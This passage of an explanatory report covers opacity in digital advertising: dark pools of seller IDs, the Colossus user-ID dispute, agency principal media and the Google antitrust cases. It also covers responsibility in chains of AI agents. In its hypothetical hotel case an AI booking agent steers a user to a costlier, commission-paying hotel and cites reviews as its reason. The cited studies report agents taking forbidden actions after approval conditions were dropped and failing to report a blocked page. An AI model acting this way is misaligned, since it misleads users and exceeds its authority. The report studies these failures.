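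An intermediary can produce the same result without a secret deal between publishers. Small publishers often hire a firm to sell their space, and the firm may run all of them through its own account. The exchange has vetted the firm, but the firm may not have vetted its clients. Google has a formal programme of this kind, Multiple Customer Management, and its public documents did not make clear whether Google or its partners had to check the websites. Vekaria and colleagues describe this as a breakdown in the delegation of trust, because Google gave its partners the power to manage seller IDs without a matching duty to vet the sites that used them.

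### How common shared identities were in 2022

In February 2022 the team collected ads.txt files from about 20,000 of the web's 100,000 most popular sites, and from whichever of 669 misinformation sites had one. It then followed the names in those files to the exchanges' sellers.json files, and from there to further intermediaries, until no new names appeared. The team counted a pool whenever two or more sites listed the same seller ID at the same exchange. It found about 79,000 pools, which had an average of 70 sites each and nearly 9,000 in the largest.

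This figure counts shared IDs, whether or not the sharing is fraudulent. Using a public list of website owners, the team found multiple owners in 85% of the pools that included a misinformation site and 41% of the pools that didn't. Many of the pools with multiple owners probably come from authorised programmes like Google's.

The files also can't show that anyone used a shared ID. A website can list any seller ID in its own ads.txt, and the real account holder may never know. To find IDs in use, the researchers loaded each misinformation site twice in an automated browser, recorded the network traffic and searched the advertising requests for seller IDs they already had. When they checked the method by hand, 1.5% of the matches were false.

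This confirmed 297 pools in use across 38 exchanges. The researchers showed that 203 joined sites with different owners and 15 had a single owner, but they could not classify the other 79. So 203 is the better figure for confirmed dark pools, and it is a minimum because a browser mostly shows the winners of auctions and some firms disguise the IDs they send.

The largest dark pool seen in use linked 47 misinformation sites through an ID at the exchange PubMatic, but PubMatic's sellers.json had no entry for that ID. A DSP that looked up the ID would have found it missing and could have declined to bid.

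Buyers may be reluctant to enforce the rules strictly because honest sites break them too. Among ordinary sites about as popular as the misinformation sites, 65% listed at least one seller ID that was missing from the exchange's file, compared with 83% of the misinformation sites. A DSP that boycotted every site with such an error would lose most of the ordinary ones. Rejecting only the requests that used a missing ID would still turn away some honest sellers whose records were out of date.

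The team found bigger problems with the SupplyChain object. Only 20.5% of the bid requests it captured on misinformation sites included one, and each object listed only one seller. The team could confirm 719 of the 3,796 objects against the published files, or about 4% of all the requests captured. The rate on reputable sites may well have been higher.

### Whose advertisements ended up there

The researchers then visited each misinformation site ten more times and clicked on the advertisements to see who had placed them. They recorded 4,246 advertisements from 2,068 brands. They counted a brand as reputable if its website was among the thousand most popular in the world, and 55 brands met this test, including Nike, Microsoft, Samsung and Harvard.

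More than half of the misinformation sites in dark pools carried advertisements from reputable brands, compared with less than a third of the misinformation sites outside them. Dark pooling may have caused the difference, as the researchers conclude. But the comparison does not rule out another explanation, that sites that work harder to make money both join more pools and attract more advertisers.

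The team wrote to all 55 brands and 11 replied. Eight had not known about the advertisements or wanted them there, and four confirmed they had been using a brand-safety service, which is supposed to keep advertisements off such sites. One brand had searched its DSP's logs for the misinformation site and not found it.

This reply also shows a limit of the audits. PwC matched a DSP's log with an SSP's partly by website name. If both firms had copied a false name from the same bid request, their logs would match, the prices might match too, and the auditor would record a fully traced impression on a site where the advertisement never appeared.

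All these figures describe early 2022, and the lists can change quickly. Between October 2021 and February 2022, the advertising network RevContent cut its published list from 4,727 websites to 621, removing 133 misinformation sites. Over the same period, 39 exchanges removed at least one misinformation site from their lists, and 53 added at least one.

The same researchers later found 26,100 dark pools that included a problematic site. They had earlier found 8,700 with misinformation sites, but the later search was wider. It covered the million most popular websites and counted phishing, piracy and other problematic sites as well as misinformation sites, so the higher number doesn't mean the practice had tripled.

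### Telling the firms about it

Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) ran the new search for an experiment, reported in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, to test whether firms would clean up dark pools if told about them, and which firms were able to. The study lasted nine months and covered about 2,900 organisations: 1,700 popular publishers whose seller IDs were listed by problematic sites, 644 ad networks (the study's term for SSPs and exchanges) and 635 advertisers.

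The team contacted publishers first, then ad networks, then advertisers, several weeks apart, so that it could tell whether a network acted because of the email it received or because a publisher had complained. In each round it split the organisations at random into three equal groups. One group received an email from the university researchers, and another received one under the name of Check My Ads, an activist group known for publicly shaming advertising firms. The third, a control group, heard nothing until the study ended. Each email included a report with up to 25 examples and suggested remedies.

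Four to five weeks after each round of notices, the researchers measured the pools again. They paired every notified organisation with the control that had started with the most similar count, and calculated

change = (notified after − control after) − (notified before − control before)

A notified organisation counted as having remediated if the change in its number of dark pools, minus the change in its control's, was below zero. Suppose an ad network and its control both start with ten dark pools. If the network falls to eight while the control stays at ten, the result is −2. If the network rises to twelve while the control rises to fourteen, the result is also −2, so the network counts as having remediated even though it has more dark pools than before.

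| Who received the notice | What the team counted | Share that remediated | Average change, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problematic sites using the publisher's seller IDs | 54.0% | +2.9 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools using IDs the network had issued | 81.6% | −0.7 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools using IDs the network held at other networks | 76.9% | +3.2 |
| Advertisers | Dark pools at the network that had placed the advertisement | 72.6% | +0.7 |

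If the notices had done nothing, chance would have put up to about half the pairs below zero, so the publishers' 54% is barely distinguishable from no effect. The ad networks' 81.6% is well above half, but the comparison is rough because there were only half as many controls as notified organisations, and one unusual control could affect several pairs.

The averages are less encouraging. Most notified organisations did better than their controls, but in three of the four rows a minority did so much worse that the average rose. It fell only for the pools that ad networks ran themselves (−0.7), and even that result is uncertain, because Vekaria and colleagues report averages of +0.8 for notices from academics and −0.6 for notices from activists, and no weighted average of those two numbers is −0.7. A misprinted sign might explain the discrepancy. The experiment is good evidence that many ad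 networks respond to a notice, but not that notices reduce dark pooling overall.

The replies help explain why ad networks did best. A network issues the seller IDs, so it can withdraw one or move a publisher to a different account. A publisher can clean up its own ads.txt but cannot control the other sites in its pool. One publisher admitted that it had always added whatever lines its exchange asked for. Another had cleaned up its file but did not know how to contact all the networks and problematic sites involved. One ad network insisted that the report was wrong and that its technical team had checked every site on the list. Within hours, it had added a note to its sellers.json that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

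The researchers had expected advertisers to have the most influence, because their money funds everyone else in the chain. Advertisers may have more influence than the 72.6% suggests, because the team wrote to them last, when only the pools that had survived two rounds of notices remained. But an advertiser still has to persuade a network to act, and the network would lose revenue by doing so, because it earns a share of every sale that a dark pool brings in. If the law placed liability on the party best able to prevent the harm, these results suggest it would fall on the ad networks, which can fix the fault most easily.

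### The altered user IDs at Colossus

A bid request also contains a claim about who is looking at the page. A dispute that began in May 2024 shows how hard it can be to find out who changed such a claim. Colossus, an SSP that sells ad space for many minority-owned publishers, reached The Trade Desk's DSP through BidSwitch, an intermediary owned by the advertising company Criteo.

Suppose The Trade Desk identifies a reader's browser as number 123 and stores that number in a cookie, a small file in the browser that only The Trade Desk can read. Colossus, a supply-side platform (SSP), and BidSwitch have their own cookies with their own numbers for the same browser, so the firms need a way to match them. Digiday's *Making sense of the allegations and defenses in the Colossus ad tech controversy* describes how BidSwitch does this. BidSwitch puts its number into the address of an invisible image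 that belongs to the SSP. When the browser loads the image, the SSP reads its own cookie and sees both numbers together. Later, when the SSP offers the chance to show that reader an ad, BidSwitch looks up The Trade Desk's number and forwards the request, which should arrive with the number 123.

Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising for brands, examined advertisements that The Trade Desk had served and compared the number in the bid request with the number in the browser when each advertisement appeared. The two differed for most of the impressions that advertisers bought from Colossus through The Trade Desk over several months, according to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Claims Colossus SSP Is Misdeclaring IDs In Its Bid Requests*. They always matched for 15 other SSPs. The shoe company might therefore have paid extra to reach a keen runner and reached somebody else. Adalytics' *Are user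 IDs declared consistently in ad auctions?* adds that wrong IDs also defeat limits on how often one person sees an advertisement, and distort the measurement of which advertisements work.

Each firm had an account of what had happened.

| Firm | Its account |
|---|---|
| Colossus | It had no direct connection to The Trade Desk, did not add or pass on The Trade Desk's IDs, and could not have altered them |
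| BidSwitch | It passes requests through without changing them, and any suggestion that it was to blame was untrue |
| The Trade Desk | It had known of problems with Colossus for over a year, and bought there only when an advertiser specifically asked |

Direct Digital Holdings, Colossus's parent company, went further in *Colossus SSP Files Lawsuit Against Adalytics* (2024), saying that Colossus had not known how much the IDs were worth to advertisers and that the intermediary governed how such transactions took place.

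Colossus's denial and BidSwitch's could both be literally true. Digiday pointed out that Colossus could change what The Trade Desk received without altering The Trade Desk's number. If Colossus sent the wrong BidSwitch number, BidSwitch, working correctly, would look up the wrong reader. Direct Digital Holdings replied that Digiday had confused two different fields in the bid request. Augustine Fou, the ad fraud researcher who criticised PwC's match rate, told Digiday that nothing sinister had happened. He said BidSwitch had matched Colossus's ID to the one it had on file, and neither firm could read The Trade Desk's cookie.

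Fou's explanation would account for occasional errors, but it does not easily explain why TrustX and MediaGrid, which also used BidSwitch, showed no mismatches in Adalytics's tests. Nor does it easily explain the altered IDs that other technology firms reported to Adalytics even when they dealt with Colossus directly. An advertising executive on the buying side, who ran separate tests from February to May, told Digiday that mismatches were common across the industry. That is hard to reconcile with Adalytics finding none at the other 15 SSPs, but the executive's tests never found a match at Colossus.

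Adalytics also found that the wrong IDs tended to belong to people for whom The Trade Desk had recently bid high prices. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because a DSP bids highest for the most valuable readers. Even if a fault had replaced the IDs at random, the purchases that Adalytics could examine would have contained many valuable ones. The evidence points towards a persistent fault on Colossus's side, but it does not settle whether anybody intended it.

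Checking ads.txt or sellers.json would not have caught this. The publisher could have authorised Colossus, and Colossus and BidSwitch could have described each other accurately, while the ID changed somewhere between them. To find where it changed, an investigator would need the request as Colossus sent it, as BidSwitch received it and as BidSwitch sent it on, along with both firms' tables of matching IDs.

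Adalytics sells analysis to advertisers, so it had a commercial interest in the findings. The verification firm DoubleVerify is suing it over a different report and alleges that Adalytics publishes research to promote its own platform. The court was sceptical in places but let most of the case proceed, according to the legal commentary *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026). Adalytics's commercial interest is a reason to want its results repeated, and the advertising executive's tests partly repeated them.

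Colossus sued Adalytics for defamation, injurious falsehood and false advertising within weeks of the report. According to Direct Digital Holdings' *Form 10-K* (2026), a federal court in Maryland refused to dismiss the suit in March 2025, which allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether the report was false. A year later the court dismissed Adalytics's counterclaims but allowed it to amend them. The case was still open at the end of March 2026, nearly two years after the report, with no finding on who had changed the IDs. Investors brought a separate suit and lost it in August 2025, but that suit concerned the company's statements about the move away from cookies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Direct Digital Sheds Investor Suit Over Impact of User ID Shift* (2025). The investors have appealed.

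The commercial consequences came much faster. One customer cut its connection to Colossus after the report and restored it on 22 May 2024, but sales did not recover. Revenue at the parent company, Direct Digital Holdings, fell from $62.3 million in 2024 to $34.7 million in 2025, and in October 2026 the company announced that it intended to leave the Nasdaq stock exchange (Direct Digital Holdings, 2026). The company also had other trouble, as its auditor had resigned the month before the report.

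AdExchanger noted that DSPs might have the right to withhold payment for the altered impressions. The minority-owned publishers selling through Colossus would then have lost money, although they had done nothing wrong. Their readers were real, and the false IDs came from somewhere in the ad technology.

Rijo (2026) reports in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* that BidSwitch began offering its supply partners free audits by Adalytics in September 2026. The audits are optional, so a seller with something to hide can decline. Rijo also asks whether BidSwitch can credibly audit supply that it earns money by routing.

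## Intermediaries that also trade for themselves

Honest firms would gladly fix many of the faults that held up the auditors, such as mismatched dates and missing logs. But some intermediaries earn more when their clients are poorly informed, and a standard data format gives them no reason to change.

A firm acts for a client when it spends the client's money and earns a fee. It deals with the client when it sells the client something of its own and keeps the difference between what it paid and what it charges. For example, a wine adviser hired by a restaurant acts for the restaurant, while a wine merchant deals with it. Nobody expects the merchant to reveal what it paid for the wine, because the restaurant knows it is bargaining with a seller. But an adviser who recommends wine from their own stock has a conflict of interest.

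### Principal media and rebates

The ANA's *The Continued Acceleration of Principal Media* (2026) defines principal media as advertising space that an agency buys for itself and resells to its clients. The name can be confusing because the shoe company is normally the principal and the agency acts on its behalf. Here the agency trades on its own behalf, and the shoe company is its customer.

An agency and its client can both gain when the agency resells advertising space it bought for itself. Suppose the shoe company wants 10 million impressions on news websites that charge £10 per thousand. If the agency buys them for the company and charges a 5% fee, the company pays £100,000 for the space and £5,000 to the agency. Suppose instead that the agency has already bought 100 million impressions from the same websites at £6 per thousand, taking the risk that it can't resell them all. It offers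 the shoe company 10 million of them at £9 per thousand, with no separate fee. The company pays £90,000 and saves £15,000. The agency paid £60,000 for those impressions, so it makes £30,000 instead of £5,000.

Both sides benefit, and the company may be right to accept. But it sees only the £90,000, so it can't tell whether the agency made £3,000 or £30,000, or how much room there was to bargain. The agency also stands to earn an extra £25,000 by recommending these websites, even if a running magazine would have sold more shoes.

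An audit like PwC's could miss the agency's profit entirely, because the unknown delta arises between the DSP and the SSP and the agency makes its profit outside that stretch. Only the agency knows both figures, since the company knows just the £9 and the websites know just the £6.

Rebates create a similar conflict even when the agency buys on the client's behalf. A media owner pays some of the money back to the agency, often based on how much the agency's clients have spent in total. In 2016 the investigations firm K2 reported to the ANA that agencies were collecting cash rebates without disclosing them. Larkin (2026) revisits this allegation in *Media agency concerns persist, and are more complex for advertisers*. The ANA now advises advertisers to ask whether any principal media on offer came from rebates or bonuses that they or other advertisers should have received. If it did, the agency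 may have paid nothing for the space, and the shoe company could be paying for space that its earlier spending had already earned.

### What advertisers told the ANA

The ANA surveyed its members about principal media in early 2024 and again between October and December 2025, then interviewed 16 respondents from the second survey.

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who passed the screening question and started the survey | 128 | 114 |
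| Company used principal media in the past year | 47% | 58% |
| Company expects to use it in the next year | 41% | 56% |
| Doubts whether the recommended space is in the client's best interest | 79% | 90% |
| Company has guidelines for using it | 62% | 57% |
| Company has no guidelines | 38% | 26% |
| Does not know whether it has guidelines | Not an option | 17% |

Use of principal media has probably grown. With samples this small, a rise of 11 points could occur by chance about one time in twelve, but the larger rise in expected use also suggests growth. Most respondents put less than a tenth of their media budget into principal media, though 22% put in more than a quarter.

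The ANA announced these results as *Governance Around Principal Media Failing to Keep Pace With Industry Adoption* (2026). The fall in the share of companies with guidelines, from 62% to 57%, is poor evidence for that headline. The 2024 survey had no "don't know" option, so anyone unsure had to answer yes or no, or skip the question. Among those who gave a definite answer in 2025, 69% had guidelines, more than in 2024.

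People's lack of knowledge about the practice is better evidence of weak governance. All the respondents said they had at least a working knowledge of their company's media strategy, yet 12% could not say whether the company had used principal media in the past year. When asked whether their agency contracts addressed the practice, 63% said yes, 13% said no and 24% were unsure. Many of the interviewees whose contracts covered it could not describe the terms, because another department managed them.

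A separate ANA survey of 108 member companies, published around the start of June 2026, found that 43% were concerned about their media agencies' transparency, compared with 46% in 2014. A sample of 108 has a margin of error of about nine points, so the survey shows no clear change since 2014. Advertisers whose concerns were growing named principal media as the main reason, according to MediaPost's *10 Years Later, ANA Finds Transparency Concerns Remain Acute* (2026). Only 54% had updated their agency contracts to address rebates specifically, a decade after K2 reported on them.

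The ANA represents advertisers, so its surveys record only their views. Its members also chose whether to respond, and those most worried about agencies may have been the most likely to do so.

### The agencies' case

The main argument for principal media is price. An agency that buys in bulk, in advance and for many clients can get discounts that no single client could, and it deserves some reward for risking unsold space. Clients seem to accept this, since 76% of the ANA's respondents rated lower cost as a benefit, and 54% rated access to exclusive or better space as one. One company used a statistical model to estimate the effects of its advertising and found that its principal media purchases outperformed its ordinary ones.

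Agencies can also reply that advertisers caused this problem themselves. By the ANA's own account, advertisers spent years pushing agency fees down, and some took longer to pay. Agencies under pressure from investors then looked for profit elsewhere. A consumer goods company told the ANA it started using principal media when it could not cover its agency's fees. The agency bought ad space in advance and kept whatever margin it could make, while the client's prices stayed flat. This let the client avoid cutting its advertising, though it knew it would never learn the agency's margin.

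That client made an informed choice, but clients often can't check whether they are saving money. A technology company that adopted principal media reduced its agency fees, but the agency then charged one price for its services and the space together, so the company's purchasing staff could no longer tell whether they were buying space well. Other clients doubted the quality of the websites on offer. One media executive warned that cheaper space is sometimes "less costly for a reason". Such doubts may help explain why the share of respondents using principal media on the open web fell from 68% to 43% while its use on television rose slightly.

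The ANA does not ask its members to refuse principal media, but it recommends that they get a senior manager's approval for each purchase, compare it with at least one option that is not principal media, and obtain the usual data on where advertisements ran and who saw them. An auditor would still see only what the agency charged, not what it paid. For purchases made without proper approval, the ANA suggests a contract term that entitles the client to see the agency's cost and pay no more than that, so the agency would lose its margin.

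### Google as buyer, seller and auctioneer

An agency that resells space has an interest in both sides of a sale. Google has had a role on both sides and in the auction between them. Google Ads and DV360 buy space for advertisers, DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP) is its ad server for publishers, and AdX is its exchange. When the reader opens the article on marathon training, Google may be bidding for the shoe company, running the auction and making the final choice of ad for the newspaper.

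The US Department of Justice and 17 states sued Google over this arrangement in 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found Google liable for monopolising two markets, as Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) summarises. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September. The court and the Commission agreed about the publisher's tool but not about the other two.

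| Google's role | US court | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tools | Rejected the claim of a monopoly in advertiser ad networks | Found Google dominant, and found that Google Ads favoured AdX |
| Exchange | Found an illegal monopoly | Made no separate finding of dominance, but found that Google's other tools favoured AdX |
| Publisher's ad server | Found an illegal monopoly, unlawfully tied to the exchange | Found Google dominant, and found that DFP favoured AdX |

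PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* puts Google's share of the ad server market, as the US court defined it, at 91%. Because Google tied its ad server to its exchange, publishers needed the ad server to get full access to the advertisers who bought through the exchange.

According to the law firm McDermott, the Commission also found that one Google tool, DFP, gave another, AdX, the value of the best rival bid in advance. *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a similar advantage, known as Last Look, in which Google could see the winning bid from other exchanges and then bid slightly more.

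In an invented example, a buyer on Google's exchange would pay up to £12 per thousand impressions for the newspaper's ad space, and the best bid elsewhere is £8. A buyer who could not see the £8 bid might offer £11 to be safe. If the exchange knows about that bid, it can win with £8.01, and the newspaper loses £2.99. Every firm could record this sale accurately, and an auditor who matched the prices in their logs would find no discrepancy, because the harm comes from who saw the £8 bid and when.

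### Where the Google cases stand

In September 2026, Brinkema refused to break up Google, calling a breakup "neither realistic nor needed". The government had wanted Google to sell AdX and later give up its publisher ad server, DFP. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government also wanted DFP's auction logic made open-source, which would have let publishers read the rules that decide who wins. Brinkema instead ordered Google to change how its tools behave. Google must connect them to Prebid, the main software that lets publishers offer space to several exchanges at once, and must not bring back Last Look. Google Ads may not favour Google's own tools when it bids for most display space on the open web. Publishers will receive data on AdX's bids, and a monitor will check compliance.

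Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticises the limits of the order. It lasts six years, while the government wanted fifteen, and its data-sharing and connection duties do not cover DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. The government had also presented evidence that Google tended to invent a new way to favour itself whenever it dropped an old one. Brinkema had practical reasons for not separating the systems. Separation would be complex, no buyer had committed to AdX, and in her view data sharing and connections with rivals would serve the same purpose.

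A month later, the two sides still disagreed about the details. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reports that they proposed different deadlines and disputed the monitor's powers and access to data. The Department of Justice left open the possibility of appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. In New York, Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers are pursuing their own claims against Google, and have asked the court not to delay their trial because of Google's appeal in the government's case. Their claims remain allegations until that court rules.

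The European Commission ordered Google to stop favouring its own services and end its conflicts of interest. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible, said at the time that selling part of the business appeared to be the only effective way to do this. Google proposed changes to its tools in November 2025 and is appealing the order at the EU's General Court. The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google's ad tech* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the proposal in September 2026 and that people involved in the complaint privately no longer expected a sale.

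A sale would have removed some of Google's reasons to favour itself. The American order leaves those reasons in place and forbids Google to act on them, so someone has to keep checking that it complies. The monitor will need detailed records of bids and of the information available to each tool when it bid, and Google itself will produce those records.

### Accidental and profitable opacity

The evidence from advertising indicates that some opacity is an accident of incompatible systems and some is profitable. The two kinds need different remedies.

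A useful test is whether anyone would lose money if the client could see the missing record. The firms that logged times in incompatible formats gained nothing by it, so a common format and a patient auditor can deal with the problem. The agency in the invented example would lose bargaining power if the shoe company learned about the £6, so adding a price field to a form won't make it disclose the figure. The client needs a right to see the price, a rule against the practice, or an adviser with nothing to sell. It may also decide, as the consumer goods company did, that the price is good enough to accept the secrecy.

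In practice, accidental and deliberate opacity overlap. A firm may inherit a muddled database, then discover that the muddle conceals a margin and have little reason to pay for a better one. Outsiders often can't tell whether a firm is unable to fix its records or unwilling to. One way to find out is to offer to pay for the repair. A firm that only lacked staff or money will probably accept, so a refusal is a reason to investigate the firm's motives.

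### An AI agent with something to sell

Suppose the AI agent that books the researcher's trip to Lisbon comes from a firm that earns commission from hotels. Two hotels near the conference are within her £250 limit. One costs £215 and pays 5% commission, or £10.75. The other costs £245 and pays 20%, or £49. The agent books the second and tells her that it has better reviews. This booking costs her £30 more than the first hotel would have and earns the firm an extra £38.25.

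The choice might be an honest mistake. If one hotel's price included the city tax and the other's did not, the agent may have compared them wrongly, which a common price format would prevent. But a common format would not reveal the commission. Even with a complete log of every message between her agent and the hotels, she might still not know that her agent's supplier had a financial interest in the choice.

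The commission could influence the booking in several ways. The supplier might instruct the agent to prefer certain hotels, or give it a list with the most profitable ones at the top. An investigator with access to the instructions or the list could find the preference there. But if the supplier trained the underlying model to increase revenue, the preference might not appear in any instruction, and the agent might not mention it when explaining its choice.

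Software is easier to test than an agency's staff because a tester can give it the same request many times. If the tester swaps the two hotels' commissions, changes nothing else, and the agent starts booking the other hotel, the commission is influencing the choice. The agent's supplier would have to allow the test, and has a reason to refuse if it profits from the preference.

The ANA's advice to advertisers carries over fairly well. The supplier's terms should state whether the agent acts for the user or sells to her. The agent should mark each purchase that earns its supplier money and show an alternative that does not. The user could be entitled to any commission the supplier fails to disclose. A large company buying thousands of chairs through an agent could negotiate such terms. The researcher probably could not, and she might stop reading the disclosures by her third trip, so a rule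 that commissions may not affect the ranking would protect her better. That rule would need the same kind of continuous checking as the order against Google.

A supplier that charges only its users and takes nothing from sellers avoids this conflict. But its users would have to pay the whole cost of the service openly, and advertisers spent years pushing down the similar fees that their agencies charged.

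## How responsibility is lost when AI agents delegate to other agents

A purchase can go wrong even when there is no hidden commission and every agent in the chain is trying to do its job, because each one works from the previous agent's version of the request.

### An order for certified valves

Suppose a pump manufacturer needs 400 pressure valves. It tells its purchasing agent, A, to spend no more than £10,000 and to buy only certified valves, meaning valves that an accredited laboratory has tested. A passes the full instruction to B, another firm's sourcing agent. A also gives B a payment token, a code that lets a seller charge up to £10,000 to the manufacturer's account.

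B finds a supplier and asks its sales agent, C, for 400 pressure valves at the best price. C offers them at £23 each, or £9,200 in total, and B accepts. C gives the token to D, a fourth firm's payment agent, and D collects the money. The valves arrive on time but uncertified, and the pump company can't use them.

B left the budget and the certification out of its message to C. It had a good reason to omit the budget, since a supplier that knows the buyer has £10,000 may not settle for £9,200, but it omitted the certification by mistake. A rule that every agent must pass on everything would have prevented the mistake but weakened the company's bargaining position.

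D knows the least about the order, yet it takes the step that is hardest to undo.

| What can be lost | What the pump company knows or needs | What D sees |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Buy 400 certified valves | Collect £9,200 for an invoice |
| The limits on authority | Spend at most £10,000, and only on certified valves | A token that accepts the charge |
| The identity of the requester | The pump company, acting through A | C, which is D's own client, and a token with no name on it |
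| The evidence of cause | B's message to C, which leaves out the certification | A successful payment with no errors |

An agent learns what the company wants from the instruction and what it may not do from the limits. In the valve order, certification is both something the company wants and a limit on what agents may buy, but an agent can pass on one without the other. If B had asked for valves that were "ideally certified", C would have known that the company wanted certified valves, but not that B had no authority to buy any others.

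The £10,000 cap survived all three hops because the token enforces it, and D could not have collected £10,001. The certification condition existed only in words, which B could rewrite. The company's name got lost too, so even if D noticed something odd about the invoice, it would not know whom to ask. (A signed credential that travelled with the order could carry both the name and the condition.)

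When the valves arrive, the pump company opens A's log, which shows that A sent the condition to B and that B later reported a completed order. This clears A of dropping the condition, but it doesn't show whether B left it out or C ignored it. B's message to C would settle the question. Both firms have a copy, but B's firm has a reason to withhold it, while C's firm has a reason to produce it because it shows that nobody asked C for certified valves. If the two copies differ, the company still won't know which firm to believe.

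*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this problem evidence fragmentation. It compares four kinds of automated decision system on six things a good decision record should contain. Systems that follow fixed rules supplied five of the six automatically, and systems of delegating agents supplied none. These scores come from Solozobov's analysis of how such systems work, not from a study of real failures.

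### How a condition loses its force

A condition can stop restricting what agents do even if every agent mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes invented office tasks in which an action required an approval that nobody had given. In one task, an agent had to send a summary to a vendor, but company policy required a security review first. One agent read the full record and identified the missing approval. A second wrote a handoff note, which mentioned the approval but called it a formality to complete later. A third read the note but not the policy, and asked to send the summary.

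When the notes stated the condition in full, the third agent never chose a forbidden action. When the notes left the approval to someone later in the chain, the condition lost its binding force in 76.7% of them, and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of the runs. Summarising over several simulated hops damaged more of the notes (97.2%) but led to forbidden actions in fewer runs (31.9%). A company that checks only results would therefore miss cases where the condition was lost but the order still turned out well.

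These percentages show what tends to happen once a note has turned a requirement into a caveat. They don't measure how often agents in actual use lose a condition, because the researchers decided what kind of note the second agent would write and told the third not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle.

The team also tested two remedies on 64 notes, most of them damaged. Without a remedy, agents reading these notes chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored the full condition, which stated that the agent must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do meanwhile. It also fell to zero when they left the notes unchanged but supplied the result of a permission lookup. Much like the payment token, the lookup checked the action itself instead of relying on the wording. But it did not repair the notes, so a later agent that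 skipped the check could still make the same mistake.

In the valve order, C would have to make this check, because D sees the invoice but not the valves. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated a purchasing task in which software checked every firm limit when an agent tried to act, and no agent broke one. The simulation assumed that the software could test each condition exactly. Software can easily do this for a spending cap, but a certificate may be forged or may cover a different valve.

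Information can disappear between agents even when the handover note has room for it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small puzzle worlds, each with hidden rules that fit in a 300-character note. In one setup, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a 300-character note. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as the single agent had after about four.

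Liu then let each writer read the record of every earlier round before writing its note, while the next player still received only 300 characters. In the worlds where the chain had lost the most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss, so most of it had come from summarising summaries. Liu's agents were passing on rules they had worked out for themselves and only half understood, and an order is presumably easier to copy. Still, the result suggests that C should work from the pump company's original instruction rather than B's version of it. That creates a problem, because the original contains the budget, which B had good reason to hide.

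An agent could also question the requests it receives. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out any request that does not break a safety rule, and that each agent in a long chain will pass along small misunderstandings like "an unthinking router". They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a human. This might have helped at B, which had the information about the certification. It would probably not have helped at C, because an order for 400 ordinary valves is not ambiguous.

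Information also gets lost on its way back up the chain. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search system in which one agent asked another to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The second agent could not open a page because the site barred automated visitors, and it did not report this. The first agent kept sending requests that failed in the same way. Similarly, C might have stated in its quotation that the valves were uncertified, and B might have told A only that the order was complete.

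### Finding the agent at fault

Even if all four firms hand over their logs, somebody still has to work out from them what went wrong, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand.

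Three experts named the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They spent 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. AI models then read the logs and tried to give the same answers. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2%.

Scores have risen a good deal since then. The table gives the highest scores reported in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) and in *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The two scores in each row often come from different methods.

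| Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled systems | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-designed system | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When Pro, a larger set of mostly short runs | 69.4% | 72.4% |
| TraceElephant, with fuller logs | 70.8% | 38.4% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has since reported the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compared.

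Bakish and colleagues raised their score partly by changing how the model reads the log. One agent maps which steps reused earlier work, and a second starts near the failure and follows the map backwards. The second agent moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there. In the valve order, it would trace C's offer to B's request, see that A's message to B still mentioned certification, and stop at B. With the same model, this method raised step accuracy on the automatically assembled systems from 46.4% to 55.2%.

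Small differences between methods mean little on such small benchmarks. The method of Bakish and colleagues beat the previous best by 3.6 points, which amounts to four or five runs out of 125. Several methods all score 29.3% on the hand-designed system because each found the right step in 17 of the 58 runs.

The runs are also short. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the typical log from the automatically assembled systems at about 2,400 tokens, or word fragments. They collected 50 failures with a typical log of 286,000 tokens and found that models tended to settle on a plausible culprit before reading much of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 on its first attempt and 0.608 after three further prompts to look for evidence it had not yet examined. It scored only 0.479 when simply asked to reconsider.

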